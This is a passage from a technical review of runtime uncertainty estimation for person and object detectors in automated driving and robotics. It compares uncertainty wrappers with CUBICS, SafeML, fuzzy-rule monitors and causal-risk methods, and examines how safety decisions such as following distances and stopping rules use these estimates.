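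The readable tree is another advantage of wrappers. An engineer who sees a high bound for "far, rain" can check the data for that leaf or program the vehicle to slow down in rain, whereas a high entropy doesn't show what to check or change.

A wrapper's stated confidence level is a weaker reason to prefer it, because developers can also add a confidence level to estimates from inside the model. They could sort the estimates into bins and calculate a binomial bound for each bin, as with the smoothed trees. The methods tested in the two theses and in *Query2Uncertainty* did not include this step.

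### The detector score as an input to the wrapper

Developers can combine the two kinds of estimate by using the detector score as a quality factor in a wrapper, much as the blood-cell wrappers used the network's prediction.

Suppose a wrapper for false detections has a leaf for rain with 1,000 calibration boxes, of which 100 are false. The tree could divide this leaf at a score of 0.7:

| Leaf | Boxes | False | Observed rate | Bound at 99.99% |
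|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, all scores | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 14% |
| Rain, score of at least 0.7 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 3.5% |
| Rain, score below 0.7 | 400 | 94 | 23.5% | 32% |

The score doesn't have to be calibrated to serve as a factor. It only has to separate boxes with different error rates, because the wrapper counts the errors itself. Hofstätter's results are encouraging, since the plain score ranked the boxes well even on unfamiliar datasets. Rain remains useful as a factor because a score of 0.7 may correspond to different error rates in rain and in dry weather. Ensemble disagreement or a predicted variance could also serve as factors, but the wrapper would need access to additional outputs, and the vehicle would have to compute them at runtime.

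A split on the score makes the tree less informative for engineers, since "score below 0.7" does not explain why the detector performed poorly. It also divides the calibration data into smaller groups.

A person the detector misses has no box, so the wrapper has no score to use. It could instead take the highest score among all boxes in a region, including those below the usual threshold. A low-scoring box on the pavement might then raise the estimated probability that the detector has overlooked somebody there. This would not help when the detector produces no box for a person even at a very low threshold. Developers would also have to define the factor in the same way for every labelled person, found or missed, so that the calibration data match what the vehicle can measure.

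## Other runtime estimates based on the situation

Other methods also assess a detector from outside, using the weather, the light or recent images, but their outputs differ from a wrapper's. CUBICS keeps a running estimate of the miss rate in each situation. A method based on causal risk analysis calculates a safety score, a fuzzy-rule monitor raises an alarm, and SafeML measures how much recent images differ from the training data.

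### CUBICS: counting hits and misses by situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which developers design an automated driving function, into situations. For example, combining rain or no rain with day or night gives four situations. For each situation, CUBICS counts how often the detector succeeded and failed. The counts can come from tests and later from operation, for instance from cars that run the detector in shadow mode, where it processes images without influencing the car.

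CUBICS expresses the counts in Subjective Logic, a calculus for probabilities that rest on limited evidence. If the detector found *r* persons in a situation and missed *s*, three shares add up to 1:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

The share *b* supports a hit, *d* supports a miss, and *u* stays open for lack of data. Herd and colleagues call *u* uncertainty, but it measures missing evidence and says nothing about how often the detector errs. *W* is the weight of the starting assumption, which they set to 2. If that assumption is an even chance of a hit, the estimated miss probability is

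$$m=d+\frac{u}{2}=\frac{s+1}{r+s+2}.$$

Herd and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K. The last column of the table was calculated for this report by applying the wrapper's Clopper-Pearson formula to their counts.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Open share *u* | Estimated miss probability | Bound at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.01% | 35% | 36% |
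| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.05% | 35% | 38% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.5% | 42% | 52% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 8.3% | 75% | 98% |

The overall figure does not show the poor performance in fog, although that performance was measured on only 22 persons, some of whom may come from the same image. CUBICS gives a best guess of 75% for the miss rate, whereas a wrapper would give the highest miss rate compatible with the counts. A developer could also get an upper limit from CUBICS, because each set of counts corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each miss rate is. For fog at dawn or dusk, the 99.99% limit is about 97%.

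The dataset contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a 67% miss probability for this situation, while a wrapper's bound would be 100%. Herd and colleagues consider the more moderate estimate better than concluding that the detector never finds such trucks. With so little data, however, the 67% depends more on the starting assumption that misses and detections are equally likely than on the observed truck. This matters if a vehicle uses the estimate to decide how fast to drive.

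### Uncertain rain and uncertain night

A vehicle's situation may be uncertain. CUBICS therefore gives every condition a probability and multiplies these to get the probability of each situation, which assumes that the conditions are independent. If rain has a probability of 70% and night 90%, the probability of a rainy night is 63%, a dry night 27%, a rainy day 7% and a dry day 3%. When the detector then misses a person, CUBICS adds 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03 to the miss counts of the four situations. It divides each hit in the same way.

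The fractional count avoids the abrupt jumps of a wrapper's tree but mixes data from different situations. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally common, the detector misses 40% of persons in rain and 10% in dry weather, and the car always gives the true weather a probability of 80%. With more data, the estimate for rain converges to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% instead of 40%, and the estimate for dry weather converges to 16% instead of 10%. A full Bayesian calculation would attribute more of each miss to rain, because misses are more common in rain.

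The published tests provide little evidence about the fractional count. In a synthetic test with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, the estimates approached the true failure rates, but the situation was always known. In the BDD100K test, every image had fixed labels for weather and time of day.

Herd and colleagues simulated wrong labels by moving up to half of the clear-day cases into snowy nights or foggy dawns. They conclude that such errors mainly make the situations look more alike and do not produce overconfident estimates. But their own formula suggests that moving only 1% of the clear-day persons (42 people) into fog would lower the estimated miss probability there from 75% to about 50%. Moving half would lower it to 35% and reduce the open share from 8.3% to 0.09%, so the wrong estimate would appear to be based on plenty of data.

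Updating the estimates with data from operation is also difficult because another sensor or a human labeller must establish that the detector missed somebody. CUBICS gives old and new cases equal weight, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates may become overconfident if the detector's performance changes over time.

The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each would produce 59,049 situations, most of them with little or no data. A wrapper's tree usually needs far fewer groups.

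### A safety score from causal risk analysis

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from a possible accident and work back to the conditions that could cause it. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian while moving. Their hazard analysis lists the events before and after a failure to detect a person, then links each event to measurable conditions. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, light, the sun's angle, the car's speed and the shape of the road, while braking depends on speed and the road surface.

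A fault tree connects these events with AND and OR gates. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance convert it into a Bayesian network, a graph in which a table gives the probability of each event under every combination of its causes. In an invented example, the tables might give a 10% chance in rain that the detector overlooks a pedestrian and a 2% chance that the car brakes too late. Either failure is enough for a collision, so the OR gate gives

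$$1-(1-0.10)\times(1-0.02)=11.8\%.$$

If the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path is 5%, an AND gate multiplies the two values to get 0.59%. Once the car's sensors report dry weather, the network recalculates the result using the table entries for dry weather.

Besides weather, the network has nodes for how well the training data cover the relevant scenes, how thoroughly the developers tested the detector, and how much its outputs vary under Monte Carlo dropout. It outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 with a variance. This score describes how well the evidence supports a safety claim under current conditions, so better test documentation could raise it even if the detector missed just as many people.

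Experts choose the initial values in the tables, and developers can refine them with simulation data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance connected the network to a car in the CARLA simulator, and the car received new scores as they changed the weather during the drive. They did not compare the scores with the detector's misses, so the demonstration shows that the calculation works during a drive, but not whether a score of 0.9 is safer than one of 0.7, or by how much.

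The method can also detect that a condition has crossed a limit of the design domain. Its fog classes, for example, range from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to adjust such limits to simulated drives. One resulting rule looks wrong. For a car travelling faster than 56.64 km/h in heavy rain, it accepts fog values up to about 2,600 and rejects higher ones. If the values are metres of visibility, as in their list of fog classes, the rule lets the car continue only when visibility is poorer. Because the rule is readable, an engineer can find the problem before using it.

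### Fuzzy rules that explain an alarm

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, group images by similar conditions and learn whether the detector is reliable in each group. The inputs are weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness and two flags for blur and low contrast. Each group, which they call a datacloud, has a typical example **p**, the prototype. The membership of a new image with the conditions **o** is

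$$\mu(\mathbf{o})=\frac{1}{1+\lVert\mathbf{o}-\mathbf{p}\rVert^2/\sigma^2},$$

where σ describes the spread of the group. An image at a distance of σ from the prototype has a membership of 0.5, and one at twice that distance has 0.2. A rule for each group then states whether to expect an error. The monitor learns from one image at a time, so developers can continue its training after they update the detector.

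Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K with the detector YOLOv5. It formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable. The prototype of one unreliable group is a dark city street on a clear night, which is easy to understand. The prototype of the other is a city street on an overcast day, although the monitor marks a snowy street by day as reliable. An engineer can read both rules and look at the example images, but cannot tell from the rules why detection should be less reliable under clouds than in snow.

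For each group, Salvi and colleagues also calculate the share γ of images with an error and add an allowance for sampling error:

$$\Delta=z\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of images and *z* is about 2.6 for 99% confidence. The formula fails in groups without errors. With 100 images and no errors, the allowance is zero and the estimated error rate is 0%, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound is 4.5%. Salvi and colleagues also counted errors on the images used to form the groups, not on separate calibration data.

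Salvi and colleagues then compared the monitor with other classifiers trained on the same conditions. They first counted all missed objects, then only stopped cars ahead that the detector missed. They did not evaluate persons separately. The values in the table are shares of all test images.

| Monitor | Any miss: alarm / no alarm | False alarms | Missed car ahead: alarm / no alarm | False alarms |
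|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% / 19.4% | 23.6% | 0.15% / 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.5% / 29.0% | 20.8% | 0.22% / 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% / 22.1% | 20.6% | 0.11% / 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% / 44.2% | 5.0% | 0.48% / 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% / 39.7% | 1.4% | 0% / 0.50% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupts the car without reason, but it recognised only about 4% of the images in which the detector missed an object, and none of those in which it missed a car ahead. Salvi and colleagues explain that there was little left to gain after they excluded the two unreliable groups, but the detector still missed something in about 40% of the remaining images. Their claim that the monitor improves safety more than the alternatives does not follow from these figures.

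The comparison is also doubtful. The images with and without an alarm should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector's misses do not depend on the monitor. The totals range from 39.6% to 47.5%, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same images. Moreover, the test contained only about a dozen missed cars ahead.

The decision tree did little better than random alarms, but this is weak evidence against wrappers. The tree had no measurements of distance or occlusion, and it could only output yes or no instead of an error rate.

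### SafeML: comparing recent inputs with the training data

SafeML, which could serve as a wrapper's scope check, needs no list of dangerous conditions. During development, it stores a cumulative distribution for each feature of the training data, which gives the share of values at or below any given value. At runtime, it calculates the same curves for recent inputs and measures how far apart they are. One common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two curves. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which for a single feature is the area between them:

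$$D=\int\left|F_{\text{train}}(x)-F_{\text{recent}}(x)\right|dx$$

If every recent image is 40 brightness units darker than a corresponding training image, the Wasserstein distance is 40. If the difference is 80 units, the distance is 80. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance reaches its maximum of 1 once the two brightness ranges no longer overlap.

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) write in *SafeML* that such distances "can provide a confidence level", by which they mean how far a user can trust the model in its current setting. This level gives no statistical assurance that a bound holds.

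*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) determined how many inputs SafeML needs and where to set the alarm threshold. The researchers used CARLA to train models to recognise whether a simulated car is driving safely, moderately or dangerously. They calculated statistically that SafeML needed 91 samples, then applied a safety factor of 1.3 to reach about 120, or four seconds of simulated driving at 30 frames per second. A car at 30 km/h travels 33 metres in that time, so it could be inside a fog bank before SafeML had a full set of new data.

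For the simplest model, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.019 for correctly classified samples and 0.083 for misclassified ones, so distance was related to errors. However, the alarm test was easier than normal operation because it compared series in which all 120 outputs were wrong with series that were 80% correct. It did not include series with, say, half the outputs wrong. Even so, Farhad and colleagues found a much worse balance between correct and false alarms for the dangerous driving style.

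*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML as a warning signal for a platoon, a group of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle. SafeML calculates the Wasserstein distance between each of the input's red, green and blue channels and the training data. Random resampling shows how often a distance at least that large would arise by chance. If 4 of 1,000 resamples produce one, the p-value is 0.004. SafeML flags the input if any channel has a p-value of 0.01 or less.

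The 0.01 limits false alarms for each channel, so with three channels, up to 3% of ordinary inputs could trigger the flag. It does not measure how often the traffic sign recognition errs. A Bayesian network combines the flag with the speed, the gap to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors, then selects one of six states from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle stops relying on the recognised signs and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

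### The person-detection example

Fraunhofer IESE, where the wrapper originated, has also applied SafeML to person detection. The institute's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) used a YOLOv8 model tuned on images of people from COCO. It compared ordinary and artificially degraded test images with the training data, and the degraded images were clearly further away on every distance measure.

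A distance has no natural scale, so Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* converts it into a number between 0 and 1 with the method from *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*. For traffic signs, the researchers created 1,500 batches of 50 images with different amounts of blur and fog. They measured each batch's distance from the training data and the model's error rate on it, then fitted a quadratic curve to these pairs. At runtime, the curve gives the expected error rate for a new distance. The features came from the network's second-to-last layer, so this version needs access to the model's internal values, which a wrapper does not.

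They then used a similar procedure for person detection, with COCO as the familiar data and Cityscapes street scenes as the unfamiliar data. The table shows ten batches from each dataset.

| Task | Familiar data: range (average) | Unfamiliar data: range (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Persons: COCO, then Cityscapes | 0.012–0.152 (0.06) | 0.434–0.466 (0.44) |
| Traffic signs, then house numbers | 0.000–0.112 (0.02) | 0.88–1.00 (0.94) |

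The ranges do not overlap, so a threshold of 0.3 would have separated the two person datasets. But the example does not compare 0.44 with the detector's errors on Cityscapes. A detector trained on everyday photographs may find people in street scenes quite well, in which case 0.44 would greatly overstate the danger. The result shows that SafeML can recognise a different dataset, which is easier than predicting missed detections.

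SafeML evaluates whole batches, so one unusual pedestrian in two of 50 images would hardly change the result. A dirty lens affects every image and should be much easier to detect.

### How these estimates differ from a wrapper's

| Method | Is the number a probability of error? | Confidence level? | Detects conditions outside the scope? | Can a person follow the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wrapper | Yes, an upper bound for the leaf | Yes | Only with a scope compliance model | Yes, one path through the tree |
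| CUBICS | Yes, a best estimate for the situation | None stated, but the Beta distribution could supply one | No | Yes, a named situation and its counts |
| Causal-risk method | No, a score for a safety claim | No, only a variance | Only when a listed limit is crossed | Yes, but through many tables |
| Fuzzy-rule monitor | A rate for each group during development, an alarm at runtime | Approximate, for the rate only | No | Yes, a rule and an example image |
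| SafeML with a threshold | No, a distance or a warning | No, the p-value only limits false alarms | Yes, including unforeseen changes | Hardly |
| SafeML with a fitted curve | Intended as an error rate for a batch | No | Yes, including unforeseen changes | Hardly |

CUBICS is the closest to a wrapper because both count errors in comparable situations. Its advantage is that it can keep learning, while a wrapper's bounds stay fixed until the developers recalibrate them. A wrapper is safer where data are scarce, because its bound rises towards 100%, while the CUBICS estimate moves towards a starting assumption.

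No study has tested these methods against a complete wrapper on the same detector. The groups behind them overlap. Mario Trapp is an author of both CUBICS and the fuzzy-rule monitor, and several SafeML researchers work at Fraunhofer IESE.

SafeML mainly does the job of a wrapper's scope compliance model, and Farhad and colleagues also compare the two. Developers could combine SafeML with a wrapper, but they cannot use its distance directly as the out-of-scope probability in the formula of Kläs and colleagues. The average distance of 0.06 for familiar COCO images would raise a leaf bound of 0.92% to about 7%, even though the images were inside the scope. For Cityscapes, which the example treats as entirely outside the scope, the combined bound would be only about 45% instead of 100%. Developers would first have to measure how often each SafeML distance occurs inside and outside the scope,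 and estimate how often the vehicle leaves the scope.

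## Using the estimate in safety decisions

An uncertainty estimate prevents accidents only if the vehicle or machine acts on it. Designers have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable and what the system should do above that limit. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four patterns for this decision and tests them on simulated platoons.

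### Four decision patterns

A vehicle in a platoon must be able to stop in time if the leader brakes hard. How hard the leader can brake depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. The study assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 for dry asphalt and an upper limit of 1.1. Without an estimate, the follower has to assume 1.1. A learned model that estimates a lower value would allow a shorter gap, but an estimate that is too low is dangerous because the leader could stop sooner than the follower expects.

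The patterns differ in what the model outputs and in whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed.

| Model output | Fixed threshold | Threshold depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One value and its uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| An uncertainty for every possible value | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

Suppose the model estimates a friction of 0.80 and adds a fixed margin of 0.15. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04, there is about a 0.009% chance that the true friction exceeds 0.95. With a threshold of 0.001%, the uncertainty supervisor rejects 0.95 and uses the worst case of 1.1. The safety margin selector instead picks the lowest value with an acceptable uncertainty, 0.97. At 70 km/h, this lets the follower drive 2.3 metres closer than the worst case would.

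The adaptive versions change the threshold with the risk. If a driver is supervising the vehicle, 0.001% may be acceptable, while unsupervised driving may require 0.0001%. The margin selector would then choose 0.99 instead of 0.97. Groß and colleagues point out that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 limits how finely developers may divide driving into situations. Without this limit, developers could split one serious hazard into many rare cases that each seem to need little protection.

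Several uncertain inputs have to share the permitted uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 0.001% and each of two inputs may use half of it, but one has an uncertainty of 0.0001% and the other 0.0007%. A supervisor would reject the second input even though the total, 0.0008%, is within the limit. To avoid this, the system can use all the inputs to calculate the uncertainty of the safe distance, and compare only that result with the limit.

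### The platooning simulation

The safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. It is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance:

$$d=v_F\rho+\tfrac12a_F\rho^2+\frac{(v_F+\rho a_F)^2}{2b_F}-\frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}$$

Here *v*<sub>F</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub> are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The rule assumes the follower accelerates at *a*<sub>F</sub> during the reaction time and then brakes at *b*<sub>F</sub>. The leader brakes at *b*<sub>L</sub>, which is the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s² unless its brakes are too weak to use all the grip. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

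Groß and colleagues simulated pairs of vehicles travelling at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h. The threshold was 0.001% when a driver was supervising, which was half of the time, and 0.0001% otherwise. The table gives the average distance that each method required.

| Method | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case friction | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Static uncertainty estimate from development | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
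| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern saved 4.3 metres at both reaction times, because the longer one adds the same 18.7 metres to every method's distance. The saving is 29% of the worst-case distance at 0.1 seconds and 13% at 0.8 seconds. Groß and colleagues emphasise the benefit of adapting the threshold to the situation, but this saved about 0.3 metres in their results. Replacing the supervisor with the margin selector, which uses the whole distribution, saved 2 metres.

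Groß and colleagues assumed the error distributions in this simulation and did not derive them from tests of a real friction model. They used normal distributions with standard deviations from 0.02 on perfect roads to 0.075 on ice. They took the friction values from published measurements and assumed how often each kind of weather occurs. The stated frequencies add up to 465 days a year, so they can only be used as relative weights.

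In the simulation, the component's error distribution was also known exactly. If the standard deviation in the earlier example were 0.05 instead of 0.04, the true friction would exceed the selected value of 0.97 about 30 times as often as permitted. Such strict thresholds depend on rare, extreme errors, which a normal distribution that fits typical errors may not describe well. A wrapper could avoid assuming a distribution, but it would need more than nine million error-free cases in each leaf to establish a bound of 0.0001% at 99.99% confidence. A margin selector would also need a bound for every friction value it can choose.

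Even a correct threshold doesn't directly give an accident rate. If the system makes ten estimates per second, an uncertainty of 0.001% allows an average of 0.36 wrong estimates per hour. A wrong estimate leads to a collision only if the leader brakes hard while the follower is too close. Errors may also occur singly or in long runs, depending on how successive estimates are related, and Groß and colleagues leave open how to account for this dependence.

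### A machine that slows near people

The same pattern could control a driverless transport vehicle in a factory. The vehicle normally travels at full speed and slows down when its detector reports a person in the area ahead. The dangerous error is a missed person, so the uncertainty supervisor has to slow the vehicle when the output "no person detected" is too uncertain.

Box scores cannot provide this uncertainty, because a missed person has no box. The supervisor can instead use Bayes' theorem to combine the wrapper's bound, which assumes a person is present, with the prior probability that one is.

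In an invented example, the highest acceptable value is 0.02%:

| Conditions | Person present beforehand | Bound on miss probability | Person present despite empty output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, quiet hall | 1% | 0.92% | 0.009% | Full |
| Poor light, quiet hall | 1% | 5.5% | 0.056% | Reduced |
| Good light, shift change | 20% | 0.92% | 0.23% | Reduced |

The detector performs equally well in the first and third rows, but the vehicle must slow down at shift change because more people are around. The wrapper's confidence level covers only the miss probability, so the probability in the second column has to be a cautious upper estimate. Otherwise, the final figure may be too low.

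A margin selector could set the speed in finer steps. Suppose the uncertainty about an undetected person is 0.004% for the nearest 2 metres, 0.015% for the nearest 5 metres and 0.06% for the nearest 10 metres. The vehicle could then treat 5 metres as clear. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², it could travel at 3.6 m/s and stop within that distance. If only 2 metres were clear enough, the limit would be 2 m/s. These speeds are for a person standing still, but a person walking towards the vehicle would require a larger allowance.

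Groß and colleagues also mention two alternatives to a simple threshold. Henne and co-authors proposed the first, which combines learned perception with a simpler, verified safety path. The second, SINADRA, uses a Bayesian network to calculate how likely a planned manoeuvre is to cause an accident, and perception uncertainty could become one of its inputs.

### Passing several possible scenes to the safety rules

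RSS calculates a safe distance from a single description of the scene, so it assumes that the description is correct. Groß and colleagues report that Salay, Czarnecki and four co-authors proposed in 2020 to replace this description with an imprecise one, a set of precise scenes that might be true. The proposal, called PURSS, extends RSS to uncertain perception.

For example, the camera may show a person between 10 and 12 metres ahead who could be walking or cycling. For each possible distance, the set would contain one scene with a pedestrian and another with a cyclist. A cautious vehicle would apply the driving rules to every scene in the set and choose an action that is safe in all of them. It might have to assume both a distance of 10 metres and the cyclist's higher speed.

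This works only if the set contains the true scene. When the detector finds no one, the set must therefore include scenes in which it missed someone. If the set included every such scene conceivable, the vehicle could hardly move, so developers still need an uncertainty threshold to decide which scenes to leave out. Conformal prediction could supply sets for people the detector has found, but not for those it has missed.

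Groß and colleagues note that the proposal includes no architecture for implementing it and no analysis of whether its assumptions are feasible or how it would affect performance. A large set could make a vehicle safe but too slow to be useful.

### How perception errors become missed danger

*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) examines how errors in detecting and locating people affect a robot's decision to stop. The study placed simulated stationary robots, each with a 30-centimetre radius, in videos of pedestrians recorded by fixed, elevated cameras. A robot should stop if a person comes within, for example, 50 centimetres of its edge. If it proceeds anyway, the case counts as missed danger.

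The detector, YOLOv8m-Pose, had not been adapted to these views from above and found only 43% of pedestrians in the Zara01 scene and 26% in the Hotel scene. Taiwo and Ekechi estimated the detected pedestrians' positions on the ground and combined them over time with a Kalman filter, which also gives a standard deviation σ for each position. They then compared four stopping rules.

| Stopping rule | Missed danger, Zara01 / Hotel | Stops in safe cases, Zara01 / Hotel |
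|---|---|---|
| Estimated distance | 56.7% / 77.5% | 0.5% / 0.3% |
| Distance minus σ | 43.3% / 67.4% | 1.6% / 1.5% |
| Distance minus 2σ | 37.9% / 65.2% | 3.3% / 3.4% |
| Sideways distance only | 38.8% / 70.6% | 5.8% / 3.5% |

The last rule uses only a person's sideways distance from the robot, not how far in front or behind they are. The sideways distance is never larger than the full distance, so with exact positions the rule cannot miss a danger. However, it also stops the robot for people who are far away but in line with it. When Taiwo and Ekechi used the annotated positions instead of the detector, only 5.6–31.9% of the rule's stops were necessary.

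With the full distance and no margin, the robot had no position for the person in 33.0% of the dangerous cases in Zara01 and 64.2% in Hotel. Any rule that depends on a position will miss at least these shares of the dangerous cases. With a margin of 2σ, the share missed was within 4.9 percentage points of this minimum in Zara01 and one point in Hotel. The margin therefore compensated for most of the position errors but could not help with missed people.

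A margin also works only if the estimated position is reasonably accurate. A method that estimated distance from the body's apparent height had a typical error of 1.72 metres in Zara01, compared with 0.59 metres for the ground-plane method. With the height-based method and a margin of 2σ, the robot stopped in 12.5% of safe cases and still failed to stop in 51.5% of dangerous ones.

The robots in this study proceeded whenever they had no estimate, whereas an uncertainty supervisor would assume the worst case. But with such a weak detector, a supervisor would probably stop the robots most of the time. The high miss rates are specific to this detector and these camera angles. The study also used the annotations to match detections to the right pedestrians, which a real robot could not do.

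### Why a safety margin should not follow the detector score

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) shows why it could be dangerous to shrink the safety margin around a person as the detector score rises. The researchers tested two robots in a laboratory, a four-legged one with a camera and a small car without one. A vision-language model, which describes images in text, identified objects and gave each a score.

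| Object | Average score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.87 | 0.91 m |
| Chair | 0.84 | 3.19 m |
| Cabinet | 0.61 | 1.00 m |

If the margin were 1 metre × (1 − score), a person would get 13 centimetres and a cabinet 39. People would have the smallest margin even though they were closest to the robot and could move. A high score may mean the model recognises a person easily, but the person's estimated position could still be inaccurate.

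Dwedar and colleagues also compared the score with a risk value that their system calculated for each moment. The lowest score in view explained 9.1% of the variation in risk, and the distance to the nearest object explained 36.8%. The risk value does not measure actual harm, and if the system used distance to calculate it, distance would correlate with it partly for that reason. The data also cover only 65 seconds and include many nearly identical images of the same people. The table is therefore better evidence against score-based margins than the two percentages are.

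Their system instead adds separate allowances for the robot's size, errors in the robot's own position, perception errors, processing delay and other model errors. The perception allowance uses both the score and the error in projecting an object onto the floor. If an object has no usable score, the system assumes the greatest perception uncertainty instead of discarding it.

The delay allowance covers the distance the robot travels while the system processes an image. Dwedar and colleagues estimate that processing takes 1.2 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 1.9 metres. The total margin must also include this distance, which can be much larger than the difference between two score-based margins.

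Before the robot moves, the system must identify a safe floor area and calculate that the robot will stay within it; an empty output is not enough to show that the space is free. At a staircase, the system found no obstacle to avoid but kept the robot still in all 361 decision cycles, because the stairs were not part of the safe floor area. This rule might not reveal a missed person standing on otherwise safe floor, so the robot would still need an estimate of the miss probability.

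### From detection probability to a bound on safe travel

A moving robot gets several chances to detect a hazard before reaching it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that uses a vision-language model to identify areas a robot should avoid, such as the space around a person or a wet-floor sign. The paper uses the detection probability at each distance to limit the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe area it has not detected.

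The calculation tracks a quantity that grows as the robot approaches the nearest undetected unsafe area at distance *r*:

$$D=\frac{c}{r+\ell}$$

Ravichandran and colleagues set *c* to 1 and ℓ to 0.1, with distances in metres. *D* is then 0.24 at 4 metres and 10 at the edge of the unsafe area. If the average value of *D* is at most 1, the robot can be at the edge in no more than 10% of cases, because *D* is 10 in each of them. Ville's inequality extends this limit from a single moment to the whole journey, as long as the expected value of *D* does not rise as new observations arrive.

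The number of observations depends on the robot's speed. CORE needs about three seconds to process an image, so the robot, which travels at up to 0.35 m/s, moves roughly one metre between observations. Over 4 metres, it has three chances to find the hazard, compared with only one at 1 m/s.

The vision-language model correctly identified unsafe areas in 85% of its test cases. The calculation uses a lower limit of 75%, reduced very slightly with distance. If the three observations are independent, the probability of missing the hazard all three times is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Ravichandran and colleagues derive a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will be safe.

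This guarantee depends strongly on the observations being independent. If the model never recognises a quarter of the hazards, further observations do not help, and only 75% of journeys are safe. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this case in their appendix. They say in the main text that they reserved a third of the permitted risk for scenes in which the detection probabilities do not hold, but in the appendix they reserve none.

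In simulation, CORE prevented unsafe behaviour in 28 of 30 tasks designed to provoke it. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as about 80%, so this result does not confirm the 90% guarantee. On a real robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 such tasks.

Because the detection probability is nearly constant, this is also a weak test of the distance-based method. A wrapper could provide a separate bound for each distance, but multiplying these bounds would again be valid only if misses were independent.

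### Test evidence and updates in a safety argument

A safety argument uses a structured set of claims, each backed by evidence, to show that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For the transport vehicle, the main claim might be that it rarely approaches an undetected person at full speed. The wrapper's calibration supports an upper bound on the miss probability in each situation, and tests of the speed controller show that the vehicle slows down when this bound is too high. Further evidence must cover the scope, the labels and the vehicle's brakes.

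Evidence from development may stop being valid when the factory or the detector changes. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann et al., 2026) describes how operating data can update the support for a safety claim. The method builds on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that links claims to safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence against the claim.

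In the example, a detector looks for traffic cones at simulated roadworks. In development tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. The method expresses the claim as shares of belief, disbelief and open uncertainty, using the same logic as CUBICS. During operation, the indicator records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in an image.

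The method evaluates ten images at a time. If two of the ten contain a violation, the belief is 0.67, the disbelief 0.17 and the open share 0.17. The method first combines these values with the existing evidence, then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief because of the violations. Just adding eight successes and two failures to the original counts would have lowered the estimated detection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Herd and Heinemann added the shift to disbelief so that a violation would have an immediate effect. The resulting belief is therefore a warning measure, not an estimate of the detection rate.

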